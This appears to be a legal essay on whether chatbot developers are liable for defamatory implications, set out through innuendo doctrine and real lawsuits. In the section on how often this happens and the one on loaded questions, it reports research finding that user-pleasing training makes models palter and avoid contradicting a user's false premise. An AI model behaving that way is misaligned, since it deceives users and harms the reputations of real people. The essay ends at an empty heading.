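# Defamation by Implication in Chatbot Outputs: Whether Developers Are Liable for What a Model Suggests but Does Not State

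## What a defamation claim requires, and how a text can accuse without saying so

Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false accusations. A written accusation is a libel and a spoken one a slander, so a complaint about a chatbot's text is normally a complaint of libel. A libel can state its accusation outright or leave the reader to infer it, either from how the text puts its facts together or from something the reader knows and the text leaves out. English lawyers call such hints innuendoes, while Americans speak of defamation by implication and of libel per quod. In the House of Lords' *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph Ltd* (1964), a dispute over newspaper reports of a police inquiry into a rubber company, Lord Devlin remarked that the penalties for defamation tempt scandalmongers to veil their meaning. Language models also produce veiled accusations, though no scandalmonger writes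 them.

Take a fictional schoolteacher, T, and suppose that a user asks a chatbot about T. The text that comes back, the model's output, might be any of these:

- Output A: "A court convicted T of abusing pupils." No court did.
- Output B: "T left the school in the week that police began investigating abuse there." Both facts are true, and they have nothing to do with each other.
- Output C: "T used to live at 14 Mill Lane." T never lived there. The neighbours, and hardly anyone else, know that the house was a hostel for released sex offenders.

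Any of the three outputs could lead a reader to believe that T abuses children, though only output A states this. An imputation is the accusation that a text conveys about a person, whether stated or implied.

Real chatbots have produced statements like Output A. In April 2023 the law professor Jonathan Turley wrote that ChatGPT had produced a false accusation that he had sexually harassed students, which a colleague had found while researching harassment cases. According to Browning's *Libel by Chatbot?* (2026), the accusation included an invented 2018 *Washington Post* article, an invented trip to Alaska, and a post at a university where Turley never taught. Software can also produce an accusation without a full sentence. Browning mentions a German who won a defamation suit against Google because its search box completed his name with the words "Scientology" and "fraud".

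### The parts of a claim

A libel claim requires words with a defamatory meaning, that is, words that convey something that would lower T in the eyes of other people. T's hurt feelings are not enough. According to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a casebook chapter for American law students, the test is the impression the words would naturally leave on the average people among whom they circulate. The text must also refer to T, and using T's full name usually meets this requirement.

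Someone must then publish it, which here means only communicating the words to at least one person other than T. One user reading one answer can be enough, but an answer that only T sees is not. Deciding who published the words may be harder. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) points out that the American framework presumes an identifiable human speaker. With a chatbot, courts must choose among the system's owner, its developer (the company that trains the model) and its deployer (whoever offers it to users, often the same company).

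English and American law treat truth differently. Under the common law that both countries inherited, judges presumed a defamatory statement false and left the defendant to prove it true. England has kept that rule. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 53B*, the court rules for libel pleadings, a defendant who relies on truth must specify the imputation they contend is substantially true and give supporting details.

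*Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986) changed the American rule on who must prove whether a statement is true or false. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had linked the principal owner of a company that franchised beer and snack stores to organised crime, and the trial judge told the jury that the plaintiffs had to prove the articles false. The plaintiffs lost, Pennsylvania's highest court ordered a new trial, and the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor reasoned that when nobody can establish whether a statement is true, the burden of proof decides the outcome, and whichever side bears it will sometimes lose unjustly. She held that the Constitution favours protecting true speech, even though some people whom a newspaper has libelled will fail to prove it. Her holding covers media defendants and speech of public concern, and leaves open whether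 it protects a chatbot's developer as it does a newspaper.

In both countries, what a party has to prove true or false depends on what the text means. The newspapers in *Lewis* showed that police were inquiring into the company. Lord Devlin pointed out that, depending on their meaning, such reports might require proof that there was an inquiry, that there were reasonable grounds for one, or that the company was guilty. Likewise, if a court finds that output B implies T's guilt, proving that T left in the week in question does not help the developer.

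English and American law also differ on fault. At common law a publisher was liable however careful it had been, and an English claimant still does not have to plead fault. Practice Direction 53B lists only the words, their publication, the harm, the imputation and the damages. The defendant's state of mind matters to particular defences, such as a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest. American law has required more since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people suing a newspaper or broadcaster over a matter of public concern must prove some fault. Most states now require at least negligence in all cases; a Rhode Island judgment on Justia uses the standard formula, "fault amounting at least to negligence".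 T would presumably count as a private figure, although abuse at a school is surely a matter of public concern.

The last element is harm, which courts used to presume in libel cases. The English Defamation Act 2013 requires that publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act had altered the old presumption, in a case a Frenchman brought over British press reports of his conduct towards his former wife. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another* (2019), it is no longer enough that the words tend to injure.

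| | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves truth or falsity | The defendant must prove the imputation substantially true | The claimant must prove it false, at least against a media defendant on a matter of public concern |
| Fault | None needed, though state of mind affects some defences | At least negligence in nearly all cases; actual malice for public officials and public figures |
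| Harm | Serious harm to reputation, actual or likely; for a business, serious financial loss | Actual damage. Courts may presume damage on proof of actual malice, or where the matter is purely private. Some states demand proof of financial loss for libel per quod |

Suing in London rather than New York would therefore relieve T of two burdens and add one, which may well be the heaviest of the three if only one user read the output.

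### Two kinds of innuendo

The word "innuendo" began as a technical term in written pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case in a lawsuit. *Innuendo*, an entry in the 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica, derives it from the Latin for "I nod or beckon" and gives an example: "he (innuendo the plaintiff) did so and so". The bracket told the court whom "he" meant. De Grey, an eighteenth-century chief justice whom Lord Devlin quoted in *Lewis*, held that the term meant only "that is" or "meaning". An innuendo could explain the allegedly libellous words, but if the libel depended on a fact outside them, the pleader had to state that fact separately in an introduction.

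Lord Devlin used the example of a brothel to explain the difference between ordinary and true innuendo. An ordinary innuendo is a meaning that a reasonable reader draws from the words and their context alone. If a text says that a man went into a brothel, nine out of ten readers will infer that he went there for sex, even though he might have had an innocent errand. A true innuendo is a meaning that only readers who know certain facts outside the text, called extrinsic facts, will draw. If the text names the house without saying that it is a brothel, only readers who already know what it is will make the same inference.

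English lawyers also use the misleading labels "legal" for a true innuendo and "popular" or even "false" for an ordinary one. Lord Devlin disliked "false" because he thought the law, not popular usage, had given the word "innuendo" a false and restricted meaning. The history supports him. Pleaders used to put an innuendo into almost every libel claim, sometimes only for rhetorical effect, as when they explained that calling a man a fornicator meant that he was unfit to live with his family. In 1949 a new rule of court required claimants to give particulars of the facts behind any meaning of the words "other than their ordinary meaning". As a result, the ordinary meaning came to include everything a reader could detect in the words themselves, however well hidden. The strict legal sense of "innuendo" narrowed to the kind that rests on extrinsic facts, which De Grey had kept separate from innuendo.

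Practice Direction 53B keeps the narrow sense of innuendo, a meaning that reaches a person "by reason of knowing facts extraneous to the statement complained of". But an English court can also act on an implied accusation that readers could understand without special knowledge, because the natural and ordinary meaning of words in a libel case includes, as Lord Devlin put it, "all such insinuations and innuendoes as could reasonably be read into them". He thought this set defamation apart from the rest of the law. A lawyer construing a document accepts an implication only if it is necessary as well as reasonable, whereas lay people read in implications far more freely, especially derogatory ones.

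The division still has practical effects because a true innuendo is a separate legal claim. In *Dale Vince OBE v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2024), a High Court case about a *Daily Mail* headline and photographs, the judge said that a claimant relying on a true innuendo must plead and prove both the facts outside the text and that a reasonable person who knew them would have taken the words to defame the claimant. A reader's conjecture is not enough. For an ordinary innuendo, the court needs little beyond the text.

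In *Lewis*, Lord Devlin suggested that pleaders in doubtful cases ask themselves whether they expected to call evidence. The claimants had listed as a supporting fact that the Fraud Squad was generally known to investigate serious company fraud. He treated this as general knowledge that a jury already has, not as an extrinsic fact. By the same test, output B carries at most an ordinary innuendo, since nobody needs a witness to explain what people think when a teacher leaves just as the police arrive. Output C has no defamatory meaning without a neighbour's testimony about the house in Mill Lane.

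Whether a text refers to the claimant at all can depend on what its readers know. The Court of Appeal's *John Alexander Melvin Hemming v Sonia Vanessa Poulton & Ors* (2025) concerned, among other things, a post on a journalist's website about unnamed people who were "desperate to stop me reporting" on child abuse. A former MP sued, pleading that her followers knew, among other facts, that he had earlier tried to have a documentary of hers removed and was already suing her. They would therefore take him to be one of those people and his motive to be a cover-up. She denied that the post was about him. On his case, readers who did not know the background would not have recognised him or the accusation in the post.

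### The American terms

American pleaders inherited the same devices and kept more of the old terms for them. *The Complaint in Libel and Slander* (Wyse, 1955) describes three. The inducement sets out the extrinsic facts, the colloquium alleges that the words concerned the plaintiff, and the innuendo explains their resulting meaning. A New York case of 1812 needed all three. The defendant had written that "the man at the sign of the Bible" was no slouch at swearing to an old story. The plaintiff was a bookseller whose shop sign was a book bearing the word "Bible", and he had recently testified in another case. Read with those facts, the seemingly idle remark became an accusation of perjury.

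American courts came to call a libel of this sort, defamatory only to readers who know extrinsic facts, libel per quod. It is the nearest equivalent of a true innuendo. Its opposite is libel per se, which is defamatory on its face. In *Ilitzky v. Goodman* (1941), which Wyse quotes, the Arizona Supreme Court gave an example that closely resembles output C. A writes to B that X was the only person at Y's home between six and nine on a certain evening. The letter is innocent unless B knows that someone murdered Y there during those hours, in which case it implies to B that X is the murderer.

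The match with English law is loose in one respect, because the Arizona court counted even circumstances that the general public knew as extrinsic, while Lord Devlin treated general knowledge as part of the ordinary meaning. The same text could be an ordinary innuendo in England and a libel per quod in Arizona. The classification also burdens American claimants more, because in states that follow the Arizona rule, a claimant in a libel per quod case must prove special damages, meaning a measurable loss of money. Wyse, who cited cases from a dozen states, thought that this requirement defeated most claims. He added that some courts used "per se" in another sense, for accusations serious enough to make damage nearly certain, so the label alone does not settle which rule applies.

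The American term for what output B does is defamation by implication, which means conveying a false imputation by juxtaposing, selecting or omitting facts. It falls within what English lawyers call ordinary innuendo, a somewhat wider category that also includes a single suggestive phrase. American courts, too, look past the literal words. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court declined to create a separate constitutional privilege for opinion and reserved full protection for opinions with no "provably false factual connotation", a phrase that covers what a text suggests.

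If output A is false, it is an ordinary libel, and a dispute over it would be about who published it, what fault they bore and what harm it caused. Output B contains no false sentence, and the one false sentence in output C does not accuse T of anything. Can the model's developer be liable for output B or output C?

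## How generated text comes to imply false accusations

Whether a developer should be held responsible for output B or output C depends partly on how a chatbot comes to produce such an output.

A language model produces text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, based on all the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer first adjusts the model until it predicts a huge body of existing writing well, then adjusts it again so that its answers resemble those people rate highly. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's note for clients, explains that when a model lacks reliable information, it still produces an answer and sometimes invents facts, sources or whole stories.

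Many chatbots also search the web. The software copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes a summary of them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work roughly like this, and so do Bing's. The model leaves out most of what the pages contain, reorders the rest, and joins facts with words like "and", "after" or "however". Any of these steps can introduce a false accusation even if every fact in the summary comes from a genuine web page, and in that case checking the facts one by one would not reveal it.

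### Two people in one biography

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches part-time at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and does business as "the Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle was convicted of trying to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their first names differ only in the order of two letters. In 2023, while promoting his autobiography, the lecturer discovered that Bing had combined information about the two men.

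Browning reprints the output from the complaint. It opened with "Jeffery Battle, also known as The Aerospace Professor" and correctly listed his company, military service, teaching post and three degrees. It continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", and listed the offences as seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The last sentence added two years for refusing to testify before a grand jury. The output also linked to the convicted man's Wikipedia page.

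Each of these details is true of one of the two men, but the word "however" makes sense only if the man in prison is also the man with the degrees. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a July 2023 post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, contrasts the output with an ordinary list of search results, which would have shown the pages about each man separately. Volokh knew of no other website that connected the two men, so the accusation apparently began with Bing's summary.

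The output could be read as implying an accusation or as stating one. Browning calls it "libel by juxtaposition", while Quinn Emanuel describes true facts that combine into a false statement. Microsoft could argue that the output reports two sets of truths and that readers join them. The lecturer could reply that "Battle" in a paragraph about the Aerospace Professor means the Aerospace Professor, so the output accuses him as plainly as output A accuses T. His reading seems better, since hardly anyone would notice that the facts concern two people. The spelling would not have warned them either, because Quinn Emanuel's copy of the output gives the lecturer the convict's spelling.

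Battle reported the error through Bing's feedback tool. According to his complaint, the text disappeared several times and came back under other addresses. A lawyer's letter gave Microsoft until 3 July 2023 to respond, and on 7 July Battle sued for $25 million, representing himself.

In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding the question of libel. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and the account's terms required arbitration of disputes about the company's services, including Bing and its chatbot Copilot. He objected that Microsoft had introduced new terms after he sued. According to Microsoft's records, he had accepted the latest version in October 2023. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby held that he had also agreed to the August 2022 version, whose arbitration clause was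 the same in all material respects and covered "any claim or controversy" about the services "under any legal theory". She ordered arbitration and stayed the lawsuit on 23 October 2024. When the law firm Haynes Boone reviewed the American cases about a year later, the docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

That obstacle came from Battle's contract, not from libel law. If T has never accepted a company's terms, T has not agreed to arbitrate with it.

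A model can also link a person to a real case but misstate their role. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery that he had reported as a whistleblower. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes whose trials he had covered. These false versions were presumably likely continuations because both men's names appear in print near words for crimes. The same thing can happen to companies. Google's AI Overview named the Minnesota firm Wolf River Electric as a defendant in the state attorney general's real lawsuit against other solar companies. ASIS International (2026) describes a German dispute in which an AI Overview falsely tied two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes. A German court held Google liable, according to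 Bonk's *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers* (2026).

Those outputs stated falsehoods outright, but the same confusion could also produce a true sentence that implies a false accusation. If a chatbot wrote of a court reporter that "his name comes up in several abuse trials", that would be true, but many readers would suspect him of abuse.

### Accurate facts that mislead

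Suppose that T coached the school swimming team until 2019, when he moved house, and that in the same year police began to investigate abuse at a private swimming club in the town. A user asks about T, and a search returns a staff page and a local news story. The summary might be:

"T coached swimming at the school until 2019. That year, police opened an investigation into abuse at a local swimming club."

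Both sentences are true, and neither page connects T with the investigation. The implied connection comes from the order of the sentences and the loss of their original context. Writers generally put two facts about a person together because one bears on the other, and readers expect this. A model trained on such writing will imitate the arrangement whether or not the facts are related. In court, the parties would dispute whether a reasonable reader would infer the accusation from that arrangement.

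Omitting one fact can also imply a false accusation. Suppose that prosecutors charged T with assaulting a pupil in 2021 and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An output that reads "In 2021 prosecutors charged T with assaulting a pupil" is accurate but omits the acquittal, the most important fact. Browning's example of "libel by omission" is a text that describes the manslaughter case against the actor Alec Baldwin, over a fatal shooting on a film set, but omits that the judge dismissed it. A model might omit the exonerating fact for ordinary reasons. An arrest may attract more articles than an acquittal, so the model has more text about it to draw on. The developer may have finished collecting training text before the verdict. Or a search may find the story about the charge and miss the one about the acquittal.

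A picture placed beside text can also imply a false accusation. On 11 October 2023 MSN, Microsoft's news portal, ran the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" above a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known Irish radio presenter. Fanning was not the man facing trial. According to the Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case*, the article said that legal restrictions prevented it from identifying the accused, who was charged with sexual activity with a child under 12. The text named nobody, so only the photograph pointed readers to Fanning.

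Hill and Hsu investigated the story for *The New York Times* in 2024 and traced it to BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong news site licensed to supply MSN. An employee said BNN had used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's article. Since the original named no one, the software presumably paired the text with a stock picture of a prominent Irish broadcaster. The journalist credited with the article said the tool had assigned it to her at random. The story stayed on the default home page of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland for hours and came down the next day.

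Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft in the Irish High Court, complaining that readers understood the article to mean that he had engaged in sexual acts with minors and was a criminal. The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024) reports that, at a hearing on 15 January 2024, Mr Justice Ferriter allowed Fanning to serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong. The judge adjourned his request to serve Microsoft's American parent company because he saw no initial evidence that it had published the article separately. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary had accepted service and argued that it was only an intermediary under the European e-commerce directive. BNN stopped publishing that April, and Microsoft ended its licence. Later press coverage does not appear to mention a judgment or a settlement.

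Fanning's case differs from a chatbot's answer to a single user because a news site published the text to a large audience. The mistake is older than AI. Browning cites the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, which illustrated a report on the indictment of one lawyer named Fitzhugh with a photograph of another. The second Fitzhugh won a negligence verdict, which the state's supreme court upheld. Generated images have led to a similar complaint. Quinn Emanuel mentions a January 2026 class action against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in which the plaintiff alleges that Grok's sexualised pictures of her gave the false impression that they were real photographs.

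### From an allegation to a finding

Legal disputes often end without anyone deciding what happened, and a short summary can easily hide that. Suppose a source reads "T denied misconduct and settled the claim." A summary might turn this into "T's misconduct led to a settlement." The phrase "T's misconduct" implies that the misconduct occurred, which T denied and the settlement left undecided.

In 2026 Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over a change of this kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, had accused him and his company of a fraudulent and unregistered sale of crypto tokens that raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a federal court ruled without a trial that he had failed to register the sale, but declined to do the same on fraud because the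 two sides genuinely disputed the facts. The parties then settled, so the case ended without a finding that he committed fraud. Grybniak accepted a $100,000 penalty and a permanent injunction "without admitting or denying" the SEC's allegations.

The AI outputs allegedly went further. One described Grybniak as "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations and engaging in deceptive conduct". Another, from Grok, cited both the SEC and "a federal court ruling" for the claim that he had "committed securities fraud and related violations". Volokh observes that the SEC reference seems quite true but the court reference seems incorrect. Grybniak alleges that the outputs continued after he told both companies of the error.

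The SEC's press release put the court ruling against Grybniak and the final judgment next to a long account of the alleged deception, so a model's summary could easily attach the ruling to the wrong accusation. Unlike the outputs about Battle, those about Grybniak do not confuse him with anyone else. Volokh compares the claim to the common complaint that a newspaper has overstated the allegations in a document.

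Google and X could point out that an accurate summary would also have damaged Grybniak, since it would have mentioned the SEC's accusation, the penalty and the injunction. But a reader who learns that a regulator accused someone of fraud and later settled can still wonder whether he did it, while a court's finding removes that doubt. Lord Devlin drew a similar line in *Lewis* between reasonable grounds for an inquiry and guilt. Grybniak also stresses that none of the legal provisions in his settlement requires an intent to defraud. On Volokh's account of the record, Grybniak seems to have the stronger argument about whether the error made him look worse, although the companies might still win on other grounds, such as fault.

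### Loaded questions and evasive answers

A user's question is part of the text that the model continues, so an accusation in the question can shape the answer. Suppose a parent types, "Why did the school cover up what T did to those children?" The output might be:

"Schools sometimes handle these matters privately because they fear bad publicity or legal claims. Governors may also have wanted to spare the families a trial."

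The answer does not mention T or abuse, and as a general remark about schools it may well be true. As a reply to that question, though, it implies there was something to cover up. A better answer would start with the fact that there is no record of any such thing, but that would contradict the user, and training on users' ratings can teach a model to avoid doing so.

In the exchange behind *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first American lawsuit over alleged libel by a chatbot, Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. The summary falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. Riehl then asked for the part of the complaint that concerned Walters. The real complaint never mentioned Walters, but Riehl had asked as if it did, and ChatGPT invented a paragraph. When Riehl asked for the complete text, ChatGPT invented an entire complaint with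 a wrong case number. A developer can argue that a user who asks a leading question introduced the accusation, but that defence depends on what the user could reasonably believe.

A chatbot's caution can also imply a false accusation. Companies train chatbots not to answer some kinds of question, particularly about private people and crime. If a user asks what T is like as a teacher and the chatbot replies "I'm not able to discuss the allegations against T", the user infers that there are allegations, even if there are none. The sentence "There is no confirmed evidence that T harmed any pupils" also suggests that T is under suspicion, since few people would write it about a teacher whom nobody suspected.

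The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over outputs that placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when he was at home in Tennessee. One output, from December 2024, was worded like careful journalism. It said his "involvement in the January 6th Capitol riot has raised concerns", acknowledged his denial, and then cited fictitious photographs and videos that supposedly showed him there. Including his real denial probably made the passage more believable, since readers expect a fair report of a real controversy to include one. According to the complaint, Starbuck's lawyer had been writing to Meta for months by December 2024. The parties settled in August 2025.

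### How often this happens

Among the habits behind these outputs that researchers have measured, the closest to implication is paltering, or misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mentioning an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. In one experiment, a model that advised shoppers on products paltered about 58% more after training of the sort companies use to make answers please users. In a separate test of 2,400 scenarios, with models acting as 100 different AI assistants, prompting a model to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering. These results concern sales talk and advice, where an assistant might gain by making something sound better than it is. They do not show that the same training makes a model more likely to insinuate that a teacher is a criminal.

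News summaries are closer to T's situation. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists worked in 14 languages and assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or wrong attributions, and 20% had major errors of accuracy, including outdated information. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope months after his death, and a similarly outdated answer could omit T's acquittal. The 45% figure includes significant problems of every kind, so it does not indicate how many answers would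 harm anyone's reputation.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%, although only a fifth of its responses are false. The firm's tests in autumn 2026 found large differences between leading models, which suggests that a developer has considerable influence over how often its model guesses. A low rate would reduce invented convictions like the one in output A, but it would do little about output B, which contains no false statement. A model that declines more often also has more chances to decline in a way that casts suspicion.

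None of the three measured implied accusations against real people. That would be harder than testing stated facts, such as dates or convictions, which researchers can check against records. An implication exists only in what readers infer, so a researcher would have to show them the outputs, ask what they now believe about the person, and compare their answers with the truth.

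## Meanings that readers draw from the words alone

In an English court, the judge reads the words and decides what they mean, including what they imply. Neither side may call witnesses to say how they understood the words. American courts begin with the recipient's understanding and leave more to the jury, but judges first rule out some implications, and they disagree about which ones.

No UK court had given judgment on AI-generated libel by November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Any account of how an English judge would read a chatbot's answer is therefore an inference from how judges have read newspapers and books.

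### The reasonable reader

English judges usually take their principles on meaning from *Koutsogiannis v The Random House Group Ltd* (2019), in which the High Court judge Nicklin collected them from about a dozen earlier cases. Judges ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the words. This reader can read between the lines and may indulge in some loose thinking, but is not "avid for scandal" and so does not always choose the worst available meaning. Always choosing the mildest would be naive. Judges reject strained readings, and it is not enough for a claimant that someone might take the words badly. The publisher's intention is irrelevant.

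Judges are supposed to form an impression of a text rather than parse it. Nicklin read the whole of *The Spider Network*, a book about bankers who manipulated the interest rate Libor, before looking at either side's proposed meaning. The claimant, a former UBS trader whom the book calls "Pete the Greek", said it meant that he had taken part in a dishonest and criminal conspiracy. The publisher said it meant that he had joined many others in nudging the rate to suit their trades. Nicklin largely agreed with the publisher, though he added that the manipulation could have cost a very large number of people money. He left out "dishonestly" and "criminally", which the author had not applied to the claimant. The book also reported that the financial regulator had cleared him of dishonesty. Nicklin imagined a book group arguing over which of the bankers were criminals, and thought its members might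 well disagree about morality but not about what the book meant.

The same distinction would matter for a chatbot. Suppose an output accurately reports that T married a former pupil when she was 25. Some readers will think badly of him, but that is their own judgment. Output B, by contrast, prompts readers to believe a factual claim, that T had something to do with the abuse.

Under the single meaning rule, the judge must also settle on one meaning, however differently real people read the words. If 40 readers in 100 would see an accusation in a sentence and 60 would not, the claimant may well recover nothing for the 40. The Court of Appeal applied the rule in *Slim v Daily Telegraph* (1968), a case about two letters to the editor. According to the case summary *Courts to Settle upon a single meaning if disputed*, the judgments included a complaint that the law of defamation "has passed beyond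 redemption by the courts". Nicklin concedes that settling on one meaning is artificial. In 2010 the Court of Appeal refused to extend the rule to malicious falsehood, a related claim for false statements that cause financial loss.

The rule has faults, but it gives a court a manageable way to decide what a newspaper article means, since the readers cannot all give evidence. A chatbot's output may have only one reader, who could tell the court how he understood it. The court would still ask how a hypothetical reader would understand the output, so T could lose even if it convinced the actual user that T was an abuser.

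The brewers Henty & Sons told their customers that they would not accept cheques drawn on the Capital and Counties Bank, and a run on the bank followed. The House of Lords held in 1882 that the notice was not libellous, since a firm might refuse a bank's cheques for many reasons. Helenus Milmo, a barrister in *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph*, illustrated the decision with the sentence "X has got Y's watch". X might have stolen the watch, but there might be a hundred innocent explanations, and it would be unreasonable to read the sentence as an accusation of theft.

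### From an inquiry to guilt

Milmo, who represented the rubber company and its chairman, John Lewis, had to explain why their case was different. On 23 December 1958 the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail* had reported that the Fraud Squad was inquiring into the company's affairs. Lord Reid, in a passage that Alexi's *the sting of the words* reprints, said that the sting of a libel often lies in what the ordinary man infers. He said a bare report of an inquiry would have been harmless because a statistician might have been conducting it. The newspapers admitted that the report they printed was defamatory but disputed how bad its meaning was.

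Mr Justice Salmon, who presided at the second trial, told the jury that readers might think there was fraud, or only that the police had enough to suspect it. Milmo argued in the House of Lords that the difference did not matter, because calling a man a suspect harms him only by suggesting that he may be guilty. On his argument, a newspaper that reports a suspicion must therefore prove guilt. The juries had awarded £217,000 in total, but the Court of Appeal ordered new trials. The House of Lords upheld that order on 26 March 1963, according to *New Libel Trial*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

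The Lords rejected Milmo's argument and held that the words could not reasonably mean that the claimants had committed fraud. Lord Devlin reasoned that if sensible people took every police inquiry as a sign of guilt, it would be almost impossible to give accurate information about anything. He accepted that talk of suspicion very often conveys guilt in practice, because readers go by the broad impression, but he thought a writer who chose his words carefully could report suspicion without suggesting guilt.

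Later judges turned the distinction into a scale. In *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002), a nurse's claim against *The Sun*, Lord Justice Brooke described three degrees of accusation, now known as the Chase levels.

| Level | Meaning | An example about T | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T is guilty | "T abused pupils" | That T abused pupils |
| 2 | There are reasonable grounds to suspect T | "Police have arrested T on suspicion of abuse" | That such grounds existed |
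| 3 | There are grounds to investigate whether T is guilty | "The school is looking into a complaint about T" | That there was good reason to investigate |

Brooke's levels are a shorthand, and a judge can choose a meaning between them, as one did with "cogent grounds to suspect". The levels also apply to allegations other than crime. In *Morgan v Times Newspapers Limited*, as described by Chambers and Partners, the meaning was that a barrister was reasonably suspected of professional negligence over the charges in the trial of the cricketer Ben Stokes. The judge need not adopt either side's version but cannot find a meaning more damaging than the claimant's. T would therefore have to plead a meaning of guilt to have any chance of a Level 1 finding.

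A chatbot does not lower the level of an accusation by attributing it to somebody else. Under the repetition rule, which the UK Supreme Court discussed in a 2012 case about a police sergeant and *The Times*, a defendant who repeats another person's allegation is treated as if he had made it himself, even if he tries to distance himself from it. "According to online posts, T abused pupils" is a Level 1 accusation, and the existence of the posts is no defence. Lord Devlin treated the newspapers in *Lewis* differently because they had reported a police inquiry, not a rumour.

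Output B reads, "T left the school in the week that police began investigating abuse there." This is weaker than the report in *Lewis* because it does not state that the police were interested in T, so it could hardly reach Level 1. The developer would deny that it has any defamatory meaning and would compare it to the sentence about the watch, since teachers leave schools for many reasons. But output B joins two facts, unlike the sentence about the watch, and a reader will look for a connection between them.

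Judges give weight to hints in a writer's wording. Davies (2019), in *Case Law, Allen v Times Newspapers, meaning determination in Grenfell libel claim*, describes a libel claim over an article in *The Times* about a Mr Allen, who sat on a committee advising the government on building regulations. Mr Justice Warby accepted neither side's interpretation of the article. According to HoldtheFrontPage, he found part of Allen's version strained but thought the newspaper's version underplayed the "implications of the reporter's choice of words".

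Context would matter too, and with a chatbot that surely includes the user's question. If a user asks which week T left, output B could be a clumsy way to give the date. If a parent asks whether to hire T as a tutor, the same sentence looks like a warning.

Without a question like that, Level 3 seems the most likely single meaning: there were grounds to investigate whether T was involved in the abuse. A coincidence of dates is weak evidence for anything more, although the parent's question, or the addition of "abruptly", might raise the meaning to Level 2. The developer would probably fail to prove either meaning true, because T's departure had nothing to do with the investigation and, so far as anyone knows, nothing else pointed to him. The level would still affect how seriously the output harmed T's reputation. There is still a real chance that a judge would find no accusation at all, as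 the Lords did with the brewers' notice.

### When the rest of the text removes the accusation

The reasonable reader reads the whole publication. Lawyers call the damaging part the bane and the part that neutralises it the antidote.

The leading case is *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995). The *News of the World* had printed pictures that showed the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people having sex, under a headline about what Harold was up to with "our Madge". The text explained that the makers of a pornographic computer game had used the actors' faces without their consent. The actors argued that many people look only at headlines and pictures. The House of Lords accepted that some do, but held that the actors could not sue over the impression those people had formed, because the article had a single meaning, taken from the whole of it. Lord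 Nicholls warned newspapers that an explanation low down in an article, or on a later page, might not cure a defamatory headline.

Dale Vince lost his libel claim against the *Daily Mail*'s publisher in 2024 for the same reason. The newspaper had printed his photograph with a headline about Labour repaying a donor accused of sexual harassment, but the text of the article made clear that the donor was another man.

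The rule favours a developer whose model puts the correction in the same answer. "In 2021 prosecutors charged T with assaulting a pupil, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him" does T far less damage than its first half alone. The outcome is less certain if the acquittal appears only in reply to a follow-up question or on a linked web page, because a judge would have to decide whether a reasonable user would have gone on to read it. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes is a weaker antidote than either, since it does not identify which sentence to disbelieve.

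Context can also make a meaning worse. In the 1890s Madame Tussauds exhibited a waxwork of Alfred Monson next to its Chamber of Horrors, after a Scottish jury had found a murder charge against him "not proven". The label did not call him a murderer, but the Court of Appeal accepted that the display could be libellous. English lawyers call this the "rogues' gallery" effect. A chatbot could produce it by listing T, who had only given evidence for the prosecution, among "people connected with school abuse cases".

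### True sentences that convey something false

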